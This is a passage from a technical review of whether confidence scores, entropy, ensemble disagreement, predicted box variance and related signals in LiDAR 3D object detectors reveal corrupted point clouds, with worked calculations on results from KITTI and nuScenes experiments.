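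Their Gaussian noise shifts each of a point's three coordinates independently, with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 or 0.10 m. For outliers, they add false points at random positions throughout the space the detector covers, up to one for every ten real points. This matches the kind of salt-and-pepper noise that adds points without changing the real ones.

The added points are sparse. SECOND covers a space of 70.4 by 80 by 4 m. If a frame has 20,000 real points in that space, the highest severity adds 2,000 false ones, an average of less than one per car-sized volume. The outliers therefore hardly change the shape of any car, whereas 10 cm of Gaussian noise blurs every surface.

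Li, Sun and colleagues also tested a smoothing step that replaces each point with the average of its 16 nearest neighbours (counting the point itself) and moves no coordinate by more than 0.5 m. They retrained each detector with the smoothing on.

To judge the scores, they sorted all the boxes by confidence and looked for the largest top-scoring group in which at most 20% of the boxes were wrong. This group's share of all boxes is the coverage at a risk limit of 0.2. For the main results, they chose the score threshold on one half of the boxes and measured the outcome on the other.

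| Detector and corruption | Coverage | Coverage with smoothing | ECE | ECE with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND, 0.10 m noise | 0.075 | 0.137 | 0.119 | 0.122 |
| SECOND, 10% outliers | 0.132 | 0.159 | 0.133 | 0.126 |
| SECOND, whole cloud shifted 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| Voxel R-CNN, 0.10 m noise | 0.186 | 0.286 | 0.318 | 0.279 |

With 10 cm of noise, a vehicle could accept only 7.5% of SECOND's boxes if at least 80% of the accepted boxes had to be correct. Smoothing raised this share to 13.7%.

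SECOND's coverage on clean frames was 0.206, but that figure comes from an evaluation that used the same boxes to choose the threshold and to measure the result. In the same evaluation, coverage was 0.107 with outliers and 0.012 with 10 cm of noise. On a like-for-like basis, then, 10 cm of noise reduces coverage from about 21% to 1%, a much steeper drop than the one to 7.5%.

It is unclear why the two evaluations differ so much. Splitting tens of thousands of boxes at random should make little difference, and so should the resolution of the curves, whose 200 points are about half a percentage point of coverage apart. The position of the 20% limit doesn't explain the gap either, because the area under the precision-coverage curve also differs, at 0.244 in one evaluation and 0.336 in the other. The effect has the same direction in both evaluations, but its size is uncertain.

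### What low coverage says about the ranking

Coverage can be low either because most of the boxes are wrong, which leaves few to accept even if the scores sort them perfectly, or because the scores rank wrong boxes above correct ones.

Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes and 20 are correct. If those 20 have the highest scores, the vehicle can accept the top 25 boxes before more than a fifth of the accepted boxes are wrong, so the coverage is 0.25. With only six correct boxes, the same perfect sorting gives a coverage of 0.075, the figure SECOND reached under noise. Coverage alone therefore doesn't show whether a detector ranks its boxes badly or outputs too few correct ones.

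The area under the precision curve helps to separate them. If a share $\pi$ of the boxes is correct and the scores sort them perfectly, the area is

$$A = \pi\,(1 - \ln \pi).$$

A perfect ranking, which puts every correct box above every wrong one, gives the largest possible area. SECOND's area of 0.336 under noise therefore requires at least 10% of its boxes to be correct, and a perfect ranking of those boxes would give a coverage of at least about 0.128. SECOND reached only 0.075, so some wrong boxes must have scored higher than correct ones, making the score a flawed guide to which boxes are wrong.

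These figures also put an upper limit on the mean confidence score, which Li, Sun and colleagues don't report. The mean score can't differ from the share of correct boxes by more than the ECE. If high-scoring boxes are at least as likely to be correct as the average box, the share of correct boxes is no larger than the area, 0.336, so SECOND's mean score under 10 cm of noise was at most 0.336 + 0.119, or about 0.46. The other evaluation gives a limit of 0.40.

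SECOND's mean confidence was below 0.46, so it did not keep giving high scores to every box it output. The noise may not have lowered the mean, though, because a detector with a low confidence cut-off also outputs many weak boxes on clean frames. For Voxel R-CNN, the same calculation only gives an upper limit of 0.85, so its mean confidence could have stayed high.

The Voxel R-CNN results also show that calibration has little to do with ranking. Under noise, Voxel R-CNN's ECE was nearly three times SECOND's, but its coverage was also about two and a half times as high. Smoothing nearly doubled SECOND's coverage under noise, while its ECE got slightly worse. Li, Sun and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which lowered the ECE but left the coverage unchanged, as expected, because it keeps the boxes in the same order.

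### Boxes that appear and disappear

Coverage is a share of the boxes the detector outputs, and corruption changes how many it outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues report how many boxes SECOND produced per frame with smoothing, without it, and after two standard filters that delete isolated points. Multiplying these counts by the coverage gives the number of boxes per frame that a vehicle could accept. The table uses the evaluation in which the threshold was chosen and tested on the same boxes.

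| Corruption and treatment | Boxes per frame | Coverage | Accepted boxes per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m noise, untreated | 16.5 | 0.012 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 m noise, smoothing | 16.9 | 0.077 | 1.3 |
| 10% outliers, untreated | 31.4 | 0.107 | 3.4 |
| 10% outliers, smoothing | 26.1 | 0.132 | 3.5 |
| 10% outliers, statistical filter | 19.6 | 0.178 | 3.5 |
| 10% outliers, radius filter | 16.1 | 0.211 | 3.4 |

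Under outliers, the radius filter doubles the coverage, but the vehicle ends up with the same number of acceptable boxes. The filter appears to remove about 15 poor boxes per frame that were already at the bottom of the ranking. (The box counts come from one training run and the coverage from three, so small differences in the last column mean nothing.)

The drop in coverage from clean frames to frames with outliers may have the same cause. If SECOND outputs 16 or 17 boxes on a clean frame, a coverage of 0.206 also means about 3.4 accepted boxes. In that case, the false points added low-confidence boxes and had little effect on the high-confidence ones.

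This would make the salt-and-pepper half of the claim partly true, at least for noise that adds points. The scores of the best boxes could rightly stay high, but the mean over all boxes would probably fall because the new boxes score low. Whether confidence "barely changes" would depend on which boxes the researchers included.

Gaussian noise, by contrast, damaged the good boxes themselves. The untreated detector had almost no acceptable boxes left, and smoothing recovered about one per frame. Both filters made the results worse, reducing coverage to zero, because every point was out of place and they deleted useful points along with the rest.

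Adding noise can even raise coverage. Voxel R-CNN's coverage was 0.347 on clean frames, 0.412 with 3 cm of noise and 0.106 with 10 cm. A likely explanation is the selection effect described earlier, in which the boxes that fall below the cut-off are mostly wrong. An alarm based on the scores of the remaining boxes might register 3 cm of noise as an improvement.

At its most extreme, the selection effect leaves no boxes at all. *A Task-Driven Feedback Imager with Uncertainty Driven Hybrid Control* reports such a case for camera images with added Gaussian noise. As the noise increased, accuracy fell and the measured uncertainty of the detections rose, until the noise was so strong that the network stopped producing detections and the uncertainty dropped. A simple alarm triggered by high uncertainty could therefore turn off just when the detector has failed completely.

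LiDAR detectors can reach that point too. In *Robust Single-Stage Fully Sparse 3D Object Detection via Detachable Latent Diffusion* (2025), increasing Gaussian noise lowered the average precision of HEDNet, a voxel detector, on nuScenes from 66.6 to 20.4 and finally to 1.0. At a precision of 1.0, a mean score gives very little information about how the detector perceives the road. The experiment added noise to the network's normalised input, so its noise levels of 0.01 to 0.15 aren't in metres and can't be matched with the KITTI steps.

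### Accuracy at the same noise level

Any test of confidence also needs accuracy figures for the same frames. Li, Sun and colleagues provide them, though not consistently. In one of their comparisons, SECOND's average precision over all three classes fell to 24% of its clean value of 66.3 with 10 cm of noise, and to 95% with outliers.

In another summary, they report that SECOND retained 97.6% of its accuracy on average across the noise levels. The two results can't both be right unless milder noise improved the detector. The step from 5 to 10 cm makes up half of the noise range, so an average of 97.6% would otherwise require SECOND to retain about 90% of its accuracy at 10 cm.

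The lower figure fits the other evidence better. On a noisy frame that the researchers picked as typical, SECOND found 5 of 16 objects and output 10 false boxes. On nuScenes, a related detector's average precision fell from 0.48 to 0.25 with the same noise. In the doubtful set of summaries, PointPillars also keeps 96% of its accuracy at 10 cm. Tokuda and colleagues found PointPillars the most robust of six detectors, but the 96% figure still needs confirmation.

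The 2022 benchmark supports the contrast between the two types of noise. When Li, Wang and colleagues disturbed only the points on labelled objects, Gaussian noise lowered average precision by 1.5 points at the lowest severity and 29.7 at the highest. Impulse noise lowered it by between 1.9 and 5.3 points. A claim that confidence stays high under "Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise" therefore describes a serious problem for Gaussian noise but possibly a minor one for salt-and-pepper noise.

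Average precision and coverage can also change by different amounts or in opposite directions. When outliers were added, SECOND kept 95% of its average precision but its coverage halved, because low-scoring false boxes lower average precision only slightly but count fully in the denominator of coverage. When Li, Sun and colleagues gave each frame a random mixture of noise, outliers, lost points and misalignment, a version of the smoothing step that adapts to distance raised coverage from 0.080 to 0.096, while average precision fell from 42.0 to 31.3.

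The adapted smoothing improved coverage, but *TRIM* (2026) points out that coverage leaves out missed objects, which may have no candidate box at all.

Coverage would also be hard to use as an alarm. The researchers propose rejecting the sensor's output when no score threshold keeps the share of wrong boxes below 20%. They used labelled boxes from frames with the same corruption to find out whether such a threshold exists, but a vehicle with a failing LiDAR has no such labels. It would have to use a threshold chosen in advance, probably on clean data, and these results don't show how many wrong boxes would pass that threshold.

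### Matching each box with its noisy copy

Researchers can avoid much of the problem of the set of boxes changing by comparing each box on a clean frame with the same object's box on the noisy copy. The sensitivity measure in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* merges the outputs of seven detectors, pairs clean and noisy boxes of the same class that overlap by at least half when seen from above, and averages the absolute difference in their scores. The corruptions include Gaussian noise and randomly placed false points, both at the fourth of five severity levels.

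This measurement comes close to testing the claim about flat confidence, but it uses the absolute difference, which hides the direction of the change. If one box drops from 0.9 to 0.7 and another rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the average absolute change is 0.2, although the mean score stays at 0.7. The merged score of seven detectors may also be more or less steady than any single detector's score.

The method then includes the score change in the sum described earlier, but that sum can be a misleading measure of damage. If noise removes every detection, there are no pairs, so the score and position terms are both set to zero and the total is the 0.5 penalty. A frame on which every object was found again, with an average overlap of 0.6 and an average score change of 0.2, gets 0.6. The frame that lost every detection is therefore rated less sensitive to corruption.

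The useful figures for assessing confidence would be the signed change in score for matched boxes, the share of boxes without a match, and the accuracy on both the clean and noisy copies, listed separately for each type of noise and each detector.

### How realistic the noise is

Pham, Yang and Yang (2025), in *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, argue that most noise experiments use values far beyond what a working sensor produces. In their own tests, they move no point by more than 2 cm in total, which is the strictest of the distance accuracies specified for three popular LiDARs (2, 5 and 10 cm).

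The noise on KITTI looks very heavy by comparison. With a standard deviation of 10 cm on each axis, about 99.8% of points move more than 2 cm and about 80% move more than 10 cm. Only the mildest step, 1 cm, keeps most points (about 74%) within the 2 cm limit. The gap is even larger for outliers. Pham and colleagues cite a rate of one false point in 10,000 from a sensor manual, and the highest outlier severity adds a thousand times as many.

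Tests that inject noise larger than normal ranging error are weak evidence about everyday driving, but they may still be valid tests of a corruption alarm. Such an alarm should go off when a sensor no longer meets its specification, and the error caused by a fault has no obvious upper limit. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists, among real LiDAR failures, a faulty photodetector that produces spurious points. The 2 cm experiments are a good test for false alarms, because an alarm that goes off at normal ranging error would be useless.

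Small errors may also be harmful. Pham and colleagues report up to 23.5% fewer detected obstacles and position changes of up to 2.3 m. But these are the worst results across all their tests, including one that removes 60% of the points on each object to imitate dark paint, so they don't measure the effect of 2 cm of noise alone.

Coverage and calibration have been measured mainly at 10 cm of noise, where SECOND's accuracy has probably collapsed and there should be many other signs of trouble. A warning would be more useful at 3 to 5 cm, while the vehicle can still act on its detections, but the only coverage result in that range shows Voxel R-CNN's coverage going up.

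The pattern of the noise matters as much as its size. Independent noise on every point makes flat surfaces look fuzzy, which gives a network at least some chance to react. Pham and colleagues also move all the selected points in the same direction, as a badly calibrated sensor might, which leaves surfaces smooth.

The 0.5 m shift of the whole cloud in the KITTI experiment is an extreme example. Every object keeps its shape, so little in the input would lower the detector's scores, but the boxes move with the points. For a pedestrian measuring 0.8 m in the direction of the shift, the shifted box has an overlap of only 0.23 with the correct one, below the required 0.5. SECOND's coverage dropped to zero in this test, and its ECE was more than twice as high as under noise or outliers. A misalignment like this is more likely than random noise to make the boxes wrong while leaving confidence almost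 unchanged.

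## Noise-injection experiments on entropy and disagreement between predictions

When confidence stays high on bad input, another quantity computed from the detector's outputs might still change. The usual candidates are entropy, disagreement between several predictions, and an error estimate that the detector outputs with each box. Researchers developed these mainly to find wrong boxes and tested most of them only on clean data. Predicted box variance and a conformal method are partial exceptions. Predicted box variance has a fair test on corrupted LiDAR frames, while the conformal method's point-cloud test uses single objects and no detector.

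### The entropy of one prediction

Predictive entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. For class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ it is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k,$$

measured in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. If there are only two classes, such as car and background, the probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$, and the formula becomes

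$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The entropy of a single two-class prediction depends only on the confidence score, so it adds no information. Above a score of 0.5, entropy falls as the score rises, so sorting boxes by entropy reverses the order given by confidence and yields the same AUROC for finding wrong boxes.

For boxes that score below 0.5, entropy is a worse warning signal than the score. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leveraging Uncertainties for Deep Multi-modal Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that two-class entropy is high near 0.5 and low near both 0 and 1. Boxes with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 both have an entropy of 0.325 nats, although the first is probably a car and the second probably isn't. If noise lowers a weak box's score from 0.4 to 0.1, its entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.325 nats, so an alarm triggered by high entropy becomes less likely to go off.

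In detectors with one sigmoid per class, the two-class formula applies to each score separately. With a softmax over three or more classes, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. For example, the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same top score, but their entropies are 0.673 and 0.950. This extra information could help with objects that are hard to classify, but it isn't obvious why noise on the points would change the division in any particular way.

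### Measuring disagreement

Entropy becomes more useful with several predictions for the same object. If $M$ predictions give it scores $p_1, \dots, p_M$ with an average of $\bar p$, the predictive entropy is $H(\bar p)$ and the mutual information is

$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

The subtracted term is the average entropy of the individual predictions. What remains is the part of the entropy that comes from their disagreement.

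If four networks score a box at 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, the average is 0.725, which gives a predictive entropy of 0.588 nats. Each network's own score has an entropy of only 0.199 nats, so the mutual information is 0.390 nats. If all four networks instead score the box at 0.725, the predictive entropy is again 0.588 nats, but the mutual information is zero. The average score and its entropy therefore can't distinguish disagreement between networks from high entropy in each network's score.

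The box coordinates can disagree as well. If prediction $m$ places the box at coordinates $b_m$ and the average is $\bar b$, the total variance is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert b_m - \bar b \rVert^2.$$

If two networks put the centre of a car 20.0 m ahead, two others put it 20.4 m ahead, and all four agree on everything else, the total variance of the centre is 0.04 m².

*The Road to Safety* (Araújo, Teixeira and colleagues, 2024), a review of uncertainty methods for driving, identifies the average entropy with aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information with epistemic uncertainty. It lists sensor noise, fog and blocked sensors as causes of aleatoric uncertainty, and inputs unlike the training data as a cause of epistemic uncertainty. A noisy frame fits both descriptions if the detector has trained only on clean ones, so the distinction doesn't settle which measure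 should rise when the points are bad. The review also notes that the aleatoric part, computed this way, is only the model's estimate of the irreducible uncertainty. A detector that hasn't trained on noisy points could get both parts wrong.

A simpler problem is that all the networks receive the same points. If the whole cloud shifts, their boxes all shift with it, and the variance between the boxes hardly changes. Networks trained on the same clean frames may also make the same mistake on random noise.

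A detector also has to match the boxes from its different predictions before it can compare them, and this step can remove the strongest disagreement, about whether there is an object at all, before it reaches the alarm. In the example above, the network that scored the box at 0.05 would normally output no box, because the score is below a cut-off of 0.1. The matching software then finds three boxes, each with a score of 0.95, and computes a predictive entropy of 0.199 and a mutual information of zero. With a voting rule like the three-out-of-four one described earlier, an even split leaves no box.

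### Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and LiDAR-MIMO

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network by switching off a different random set of units in each pass. An early LiDAR example is the 2018 detector of Feng and colleagues, which first proposes regions that may contain a vehicle. Three further layers then process each region 40 times, with half of their units off. Since all 40 passes score the same region, the detector doesn't need to match boxes across passes.

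On clean KITTI recordings, entropy and mutual information were both lower for boxes that fitted a real vehicle well, and often high for trucks and false boxes. The two measures behaved so similarly that these results give little reason to compute mutual information as well as the entropy of the averaged score. Switching off units slightly reduced accuracy. The F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) fell from 0.634 to 0.625 at an IoU of 0.5. Speed was a larger problem, because the detector processed 0.3 frames per second and a LiDAR running at 20 Hz would produce about 67 sweeps in the time it took to process one.

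A deep ensemble uses several networks, trained separately from different random starting points. Its members differ more from one another than the passes of a dropout network do, but each needs its own training and storage. *GroupEnsemble* (2026), which proposes an ensemble that needs less computation for one family of image detectors, notes that the computing time of dropout and ensembles grows in proportion to the number of passes.

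LiDAR-MIMO ("multi-input multi-output"), the method of Pitropov and colleagues, avoids the repeated passes. During training, the detector receives two different frames at once, converts each into a map of features seen from above, and sends the stacked maps through one shared network with two output heads. Each head has to find the objects in its own frame. In use, the detector stacks two copies of the same map, and the heads give two partly independent predictions in a single pass. The researchers stopped at two heads because PointPillars and SECOND didn't have the capacity for three.

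They compared the methods on clean KITTI frames. These are the PointPillars results:

| Method | Passes | Time per frame | Mean average precision | False boxes on background | Class calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 1 | 36 ms | 62.4 | 47,028 | not reported |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4 | 100 ms | 61.7 | 39,274 | 0.230 |
| Ensemble of four | 4 | 112 ms | 67.2 | 31,844 | 0.200 |
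| Ensemble of two | 2 | 64 ms | 65.4 | 82,842 | 0.216 |
| LiDAR-MIMO | 1 | 45 ms | 64.6 | 56,988 | 0.207 |

LiDAR-MIMO is clearly the fastest way to get more than one prediction, and it runs within the 50 ms between sweeps of a 20 Hz LiDAR. Its gain in precision is less certain. Some of it may come from longer training, since the methods with several predictions were trained for 120 rounds and the ordinary detector for 80. With SECOND, the gain was only 0.1 (65.5 against 65.4).

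The calibration column has no figure for the ordinary detector, so it can't show whether any of the methods gives better probabilities than a single prediction. The experiment also provides little evidence about corruption, because it included no noisy frames. For the correct boxes that the researchers show as examples, mutual information was zero or close to it. That is desirable on clean data because it leaves plenty of room for an increase, but we don't know whether noise would cause one. Moreover, with two heads, LiDAR-MIMO keeps a box only if both heads found it.

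Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, obtained worse results for dropout and ensembles on nuScenes, which has ten object classes and more crowded scenes. They used a LiDAR detector built on SECOND's point-cloud encoder, with either six dropout passes or six ensemble members. The calibration error of the scores was 15.5% for the plain detector, 16.5% with dropout and 16.0% with the ensemble. Mean average precision fell from 54.5 to 51.8 with dropout and 50.8 with the ensemble. The researchers blame the matching step, because traffic cones and barriers often stand so close together that it merges neighbouring objects. Increasing the passes from six to twelve didn't help with a camera detector.

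Poor calibration doesn't rule out a useful ranking, so disagreement might still be higher for wrong boxes on nuScenes. The experiment does show that extra predictions can make the output worse even without added noise. It tested dropout and ensembles only on clean frames, as did Pitropov and colleagues. The obvious next experiment would run an ensemble on clean frames and on copies with Gaussian or impulse noise, then use AUROC to compare how well mutual information and the plain score tell them apart. Tests of ensemble thresholds in rain and of dropout entropy in fog come up later, with the other road recordings.

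*Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) lists reliance on predictive entropy as a limitation of both methods and replaces it with a signal from inside the network, based on feature density.

### Predicted box variance

A detector can also learn to estimate its own position error in a single pass. For each box coordinate $u$, it outputs a second number, $\lambda = \ln \sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance it expects. If the true coordinate is $y$, the training loss is

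$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-\lambda}(y-u)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda.$$

A larger variance reduces the penalty for the error but increases the second term. For a given error, the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2 = (y-u)^2$, so the network learns to predict its typical squared error for objects of that kind.

On clean data, the predicted variance mostly reflects how well the sensor could see the object. In the 2018 experiments of Feng and colleagues, its correlation with distance was 0.54, compared with −0.03 for the variance between dropout passes. It was also higher for hidden corners of a car than for corners facing the sensor. The predicted variance was only weakly related to how well the box fitted, so it would be a poor warning of a wrong box. Training the detector to predict it still improved detection, raising the F1 score at an IoU of 0.5 from 0.634 to 0.651.

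Feng's 2020 detector, which combines a LiDAR with a camera, also predicts a variance for the logit, with almost no extra computation. Its uncertainty was higher for cars that human annotators had marked as "Unsure". But for candidate regions with scores below 0.01, the box variance was mostly random, because the box loss applies only to candidates that match a real object and the network isn't trained to predict variance for the others. A false box made by stray points has the same problem, even if its score is high. Feng, Cao and colleagues also tested frames in which the LiDAR and camera were out of sync. Their training method raised average precision by up to 20% on these frames, but they didn't check whether the predicted variance indicated the fault.

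The best evidence on corrupted input comes from Beemelmanns and colleagues, who applied six LiDAR corruptions to nuScenes at three severities each, though none was called Gaussian or impulse noise. They judged the predicted variances by their miscalibration area. If a network predicts normally distributed errors, half of the true positions should lie within its 50% interval and 90% within its 90% interval. The miscalibration area is the average gap between the expected and actual shares over all levels from 0 to 100%.

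The area is easier to read if one converts it into a ratio. When the real errors are normally distributed and $c$ times as large as predicted throughout, with $c$ at least 1, the area is

$$A = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{c}.$$

An area of 6.4% then means that errors were about 1.2 times as large as predicted, and an area of 16.1% means about 1.7 times. On clean frames, the area for the box centre was 31.6% using the variance between dropout passes and 23.1% using the variance between ensemble members. The real position errors were therefore about 3.4 and 2.2 times as large as the disagreement predicted, respectively.

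The learned variance did much better. The table compares it with a simple formula that computes the variance from an object's class and distance alone, fitted to clean data:

| Frames | Area for learned variance | Area for distance formula |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Motion blur | 4.8% | 7.9% |
| Snow | 5.9% | 7.8% |
| Lost points | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Fog | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| Lost beams | 6.8% | 12.6% |
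| Spatial misalignment | 8.2% | 16.1% |
| Mean of the six corruptions | 6.4% | 9.9% |

On clean frames, the distance formula is about as useful as the network's raw learned variance. On corrupted frames, the formula can't react to the damage, and its area doubles. The area for the learned variance grows by only about a third, probably because the network predicts larger variances on damaged input, as an alarm requires.

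This inference is uncertain because the learned variances on clean frames were too small in some cases and too large in others, and corruption may have made some of the large ones accurate by accident. When the researchers first rescaled the learned variances for each class on clean data, the area started at 1.5% and rose to 5.3% under corruption. That rise was slightly smaller than the distance formula's (3.7 points against 5.1). The predicted variance probably responds to corruption, but not enough to match the real errors.

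Over the same corruptions, the calibration error of the plain confidence score rose from 15.5% to 22.5%, so the scores didn't adjust as they should have either.

The variance figures cover only boxes matched to a real object, whose centre on nuScenes can be up to 2 m away, so they leave out false boxes and missed objects. They also don't show how well the variance separates corrupted frames from clean ones. Since predicted variance rises with distance, its average over a frame depends on the scene, just as the mean score does.

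### Evidential outputs

Evidential methods are meant to provide the information of an ensemble in one forward pass. An ordinary detector outputs one probability per class, whereas an evidential one outputs the parameters of a distribution over probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, this can be a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, which behave like counts of evidence for and against an object. The score is $a/(a+b)$, and the sum $a+b$ indicates how much evidence the score is based on.

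For instance, $a = 29$ and $b = 11$ give the same score as $a = 2.9$ and $b = 1.1$, 0.725, and the same predictive entropy, 0.588 nats, as in the ensemble example. But the mutual information is 0.012 nats with 40 units of evidence and 0.105 nats with 4. A single pass can therefore distinguish an object that is hard to classify from one for which the network has little evidence. A detector that draws heatmaps could output $a$ and $b$ for every cell on the ground, including cells where it finds no object, so the signal wouldn't have to depend on a box.

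This works only if the evidence decreases when the input is unfamiliar. Training only on clean frames doesn't ensure that, just as it doesn't ensure low confidence scores on noisy frames.

Nallapareddy, Sirohi and colleagues (2023) added evidential outputs to a 2D camera detector in *EvCenterNet*. They trained it on KITTI and tested it on two other driving datasets, BDD100K and nuImages, which tests unfamiliar scenes and cameras rather than a failing sensor. *Invascal* (2026) uses evidential outputs for LiDAR segmentation, which gives every point a class and produces no boxes. It presents the approach as an alternative to dropout and ensembles, which improve uncertainty estimates but slow processing. Neither paper measures whether a LiDAR detector's evidence drops under noise.

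### Learning from the boxes a detector discards

*LMD* (Riedlinger, Schubert and colleagues, 2023) uses the overlapping boxes that a detector discards around each object as a sort of ensemble. Because the detector has already predicted these boxes, the method, LidarMetaDetect, needs no second pass. It also needs no change to the detector.

For each final box, the method collects 90 numbers. They include the box's position, size, heading, class and score, the number of LiDAR points inside it, and the reflectance of those points. The method also counts the boxes that the detector discarded in favour of this one, and records the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of their properties. A final box is more likely to be right if the detector discarded twenty boxes that agree closely than if it discarded two that point in different directions. A small second model, usually gradient-boosted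 decision trees, learns from labelled frames to predict whether the final box, seen from above, has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a real object.

The table gives the AUROC for separating correct boxes from wrong ones on clean test frames. The middle column uses only the final box's position, size, heading, class and score. The Aptiv data are a private set recorded by a car-parts supplier.

| Dataset and detector | Score alone | Final box's own properties | All 90 numbers |
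|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, PointPillars | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.959 |
| KITTI, CenterPoint | 0.927 | 0.934 | 0.947 |
| nuScenes, PointPillars | 0.813 | 0.900 | 0.928 |
| nuScenes, CenterPoint | 0.862 | 0.953 | 0.963 |
| Aptiv, PointPillars | 0.856 | 0.927 | 0.940 |
| Aptiv, CenterPoint | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.928 |

LidarMetaDetect outperformed the detector's plain confidence score in every comparison, by a large margin on nuScenes and a very small one for PointPillars on KITTI. For CenterPoint on nuScenes, it also lowered the expected calibration error by 8 percentage points. The evidence for using it to flag individual wrong boxes is stronger than the evidence for dropout or ensembles, and it takes almost no compute to run.

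However, the discarded boxes account for less than half of the gain on nuScenes. For PointPillars, the final box's own properties raise the AUROC by 0.087, and everything else adds 0.028. The second model has probably learned where and for which classes the detector tends to be wrong. This helps on similar data, but there is no particular reason to expect the same patterns when the points are noisy.

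Riedlinger and colleagues didn't test the method on corrupted frames. Corruption would directly change several of its inputs, such as the number of points in a box, and the second model could then receive combinations that were absent from its training data. The discarded boxes might be a good signal of Gaussian noise if blurred surfaces made the predictions of neighbouring anchors disagree. Testing this would take little extra computation, because the detector already produces these boxes. The method would still not flag a missed object, since it scores only the boxes that the detector keeps.

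Some of the boxes counted as false were correct, and the labels were wrong. Of the 100 supposedly false boxes on nuScenes that the method rated most highly, 43 were labelling errors, compared with only 6 when the 100 were picked by plain score. A signal that rates these boxes as correct loses AUROC, so the figures in the table may slightly understate the method's performance.

### Abstaining with two thresholds

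Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of possible labels, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. Kumar and colleagues combine it with a rule for giving no answer. Their method still relies on softmax confidence, through the score $s = -\ln p(y)$, where $y$ is the true class. The score is close to zero when the network gives the true class a high probability.

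The procedure starts with $n$ labelled examples that the network didn't train on. The first threshold is the score at position $(n+1)\times 0.9$ when their scores are sorted in ascending order, so about 90% of the scores fall below it. For a new input, the label set contains every class whose $-\ln p$ is no higher than this threshold. A threshold of 2.3, for example, admits every class with a probability of at least 0.1, so a clear case gets one label and a confusing one gets several. The second threshold determines when the method abstains. The researchers set it where the share of bad cases rejected exceeds the share of good cases rejected by the largest margin.

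They tested this at five severities of simulated weather and motion blur. The AUROC of 0.993 to 0.995 that they emphasise is for ImageNet photographs in moderate and heavy rain. Their LiDAR test covers only the classification of single objects from ModelNet40, where the AUROC ranged from 0.894 in moderate snow to 0.981 in heavy fog. The rise in abstention mentioned earlier also mixes the two datasets, since the 13.5% is for mild corruption on ModelNet40 and the 63.4% is for ImageNet in rain. On ModelNet40 alone, abstention reached 46.0% in heavy rain.

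The ModelNet40 results include direct measurements of confidence and entropy on corrupted point clouds. Across the conditions, the mean top softmax score ranged from 95.2% down to 86.4%, and the mean entropy from 3% of its maximum up to 11%. Entropy more than triples over this range, but the probability left for the other classes also nearly triples, from 4.8% to 13.6%. Most of the apparent difference between confidence and entropy therefore comes from the choice of scale, so these results are not evidence that entropy is a better signal of corrupted input.

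The guarantee on the label sets depends on new inputs being like the calibration examples. With 99 examples, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If a new input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 90 of them it is no higher than the threshold. The set therefore contains the true label at least 90% of the time, however bad the network is.

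A new corruption breaks the step about equally likely places. Noise tends to lower the probability of the true class, which pushes new scores towards the top of the order while the threshold stays where clean data put it. If only 80% of the noisy scores are below the threshold, the sets contain the true label 80% of the time. This happened in the experiments. Against a target of 90%, the share fell to 84.5% on ModelNet40 and to 77.2% on CIFAR-100 photographs with motion blur. (Conformal prediction calls this share "coverage", but it is a different quantity from coverage at a risk limit.)

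Calibrating on noisy examples would restore the guarantee for noise of the same type and strength, but the guarantee would still cover only the label sets. The abstention threshold is the best compromise on the calibration examples, and there is no proven limit on how many wrong answers it accepts.

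## Experiments on signals taken from inside the network

Before a detector gives an object a confidence score, it computes a few hundred numbers to represent the object, known as features or activations. Entropy and disagreement use only the predictions made after this stage. Features may be a better signal of corruption because they can change considerably while the score stays the same. The evidence for this is indirect, since most experiments measured calibration, unknown objects or missed objects, and none reported an AUROC for telling corrupted LiDAR frames from clean ones.

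### How features can change while the score stays the same

In the simplest case, the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features, $z = w \cdot h + b$. If the feature vector $h$ moves at a right angle to the weights $w$, the logit doesn't change. With 256 features and ten classes, there are at least 246 independent directions in which $h$ can move without changing any of the ten logits.

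To notice such a movement, researchers can fit a probability density to the features of clean training data and flag any new features with a low density. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the density is proportional to $e^{-D^2/2}$, where

$$D^2 = (h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu).$$

Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9 on clean data, and the logit depends only on the first. The vectors (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) then get the same score, but $D^2$ is 2.4 for the first and 45 for the second. The second vector's density is almost two billion times lower because the two features rarely have opposite signs on clean data.

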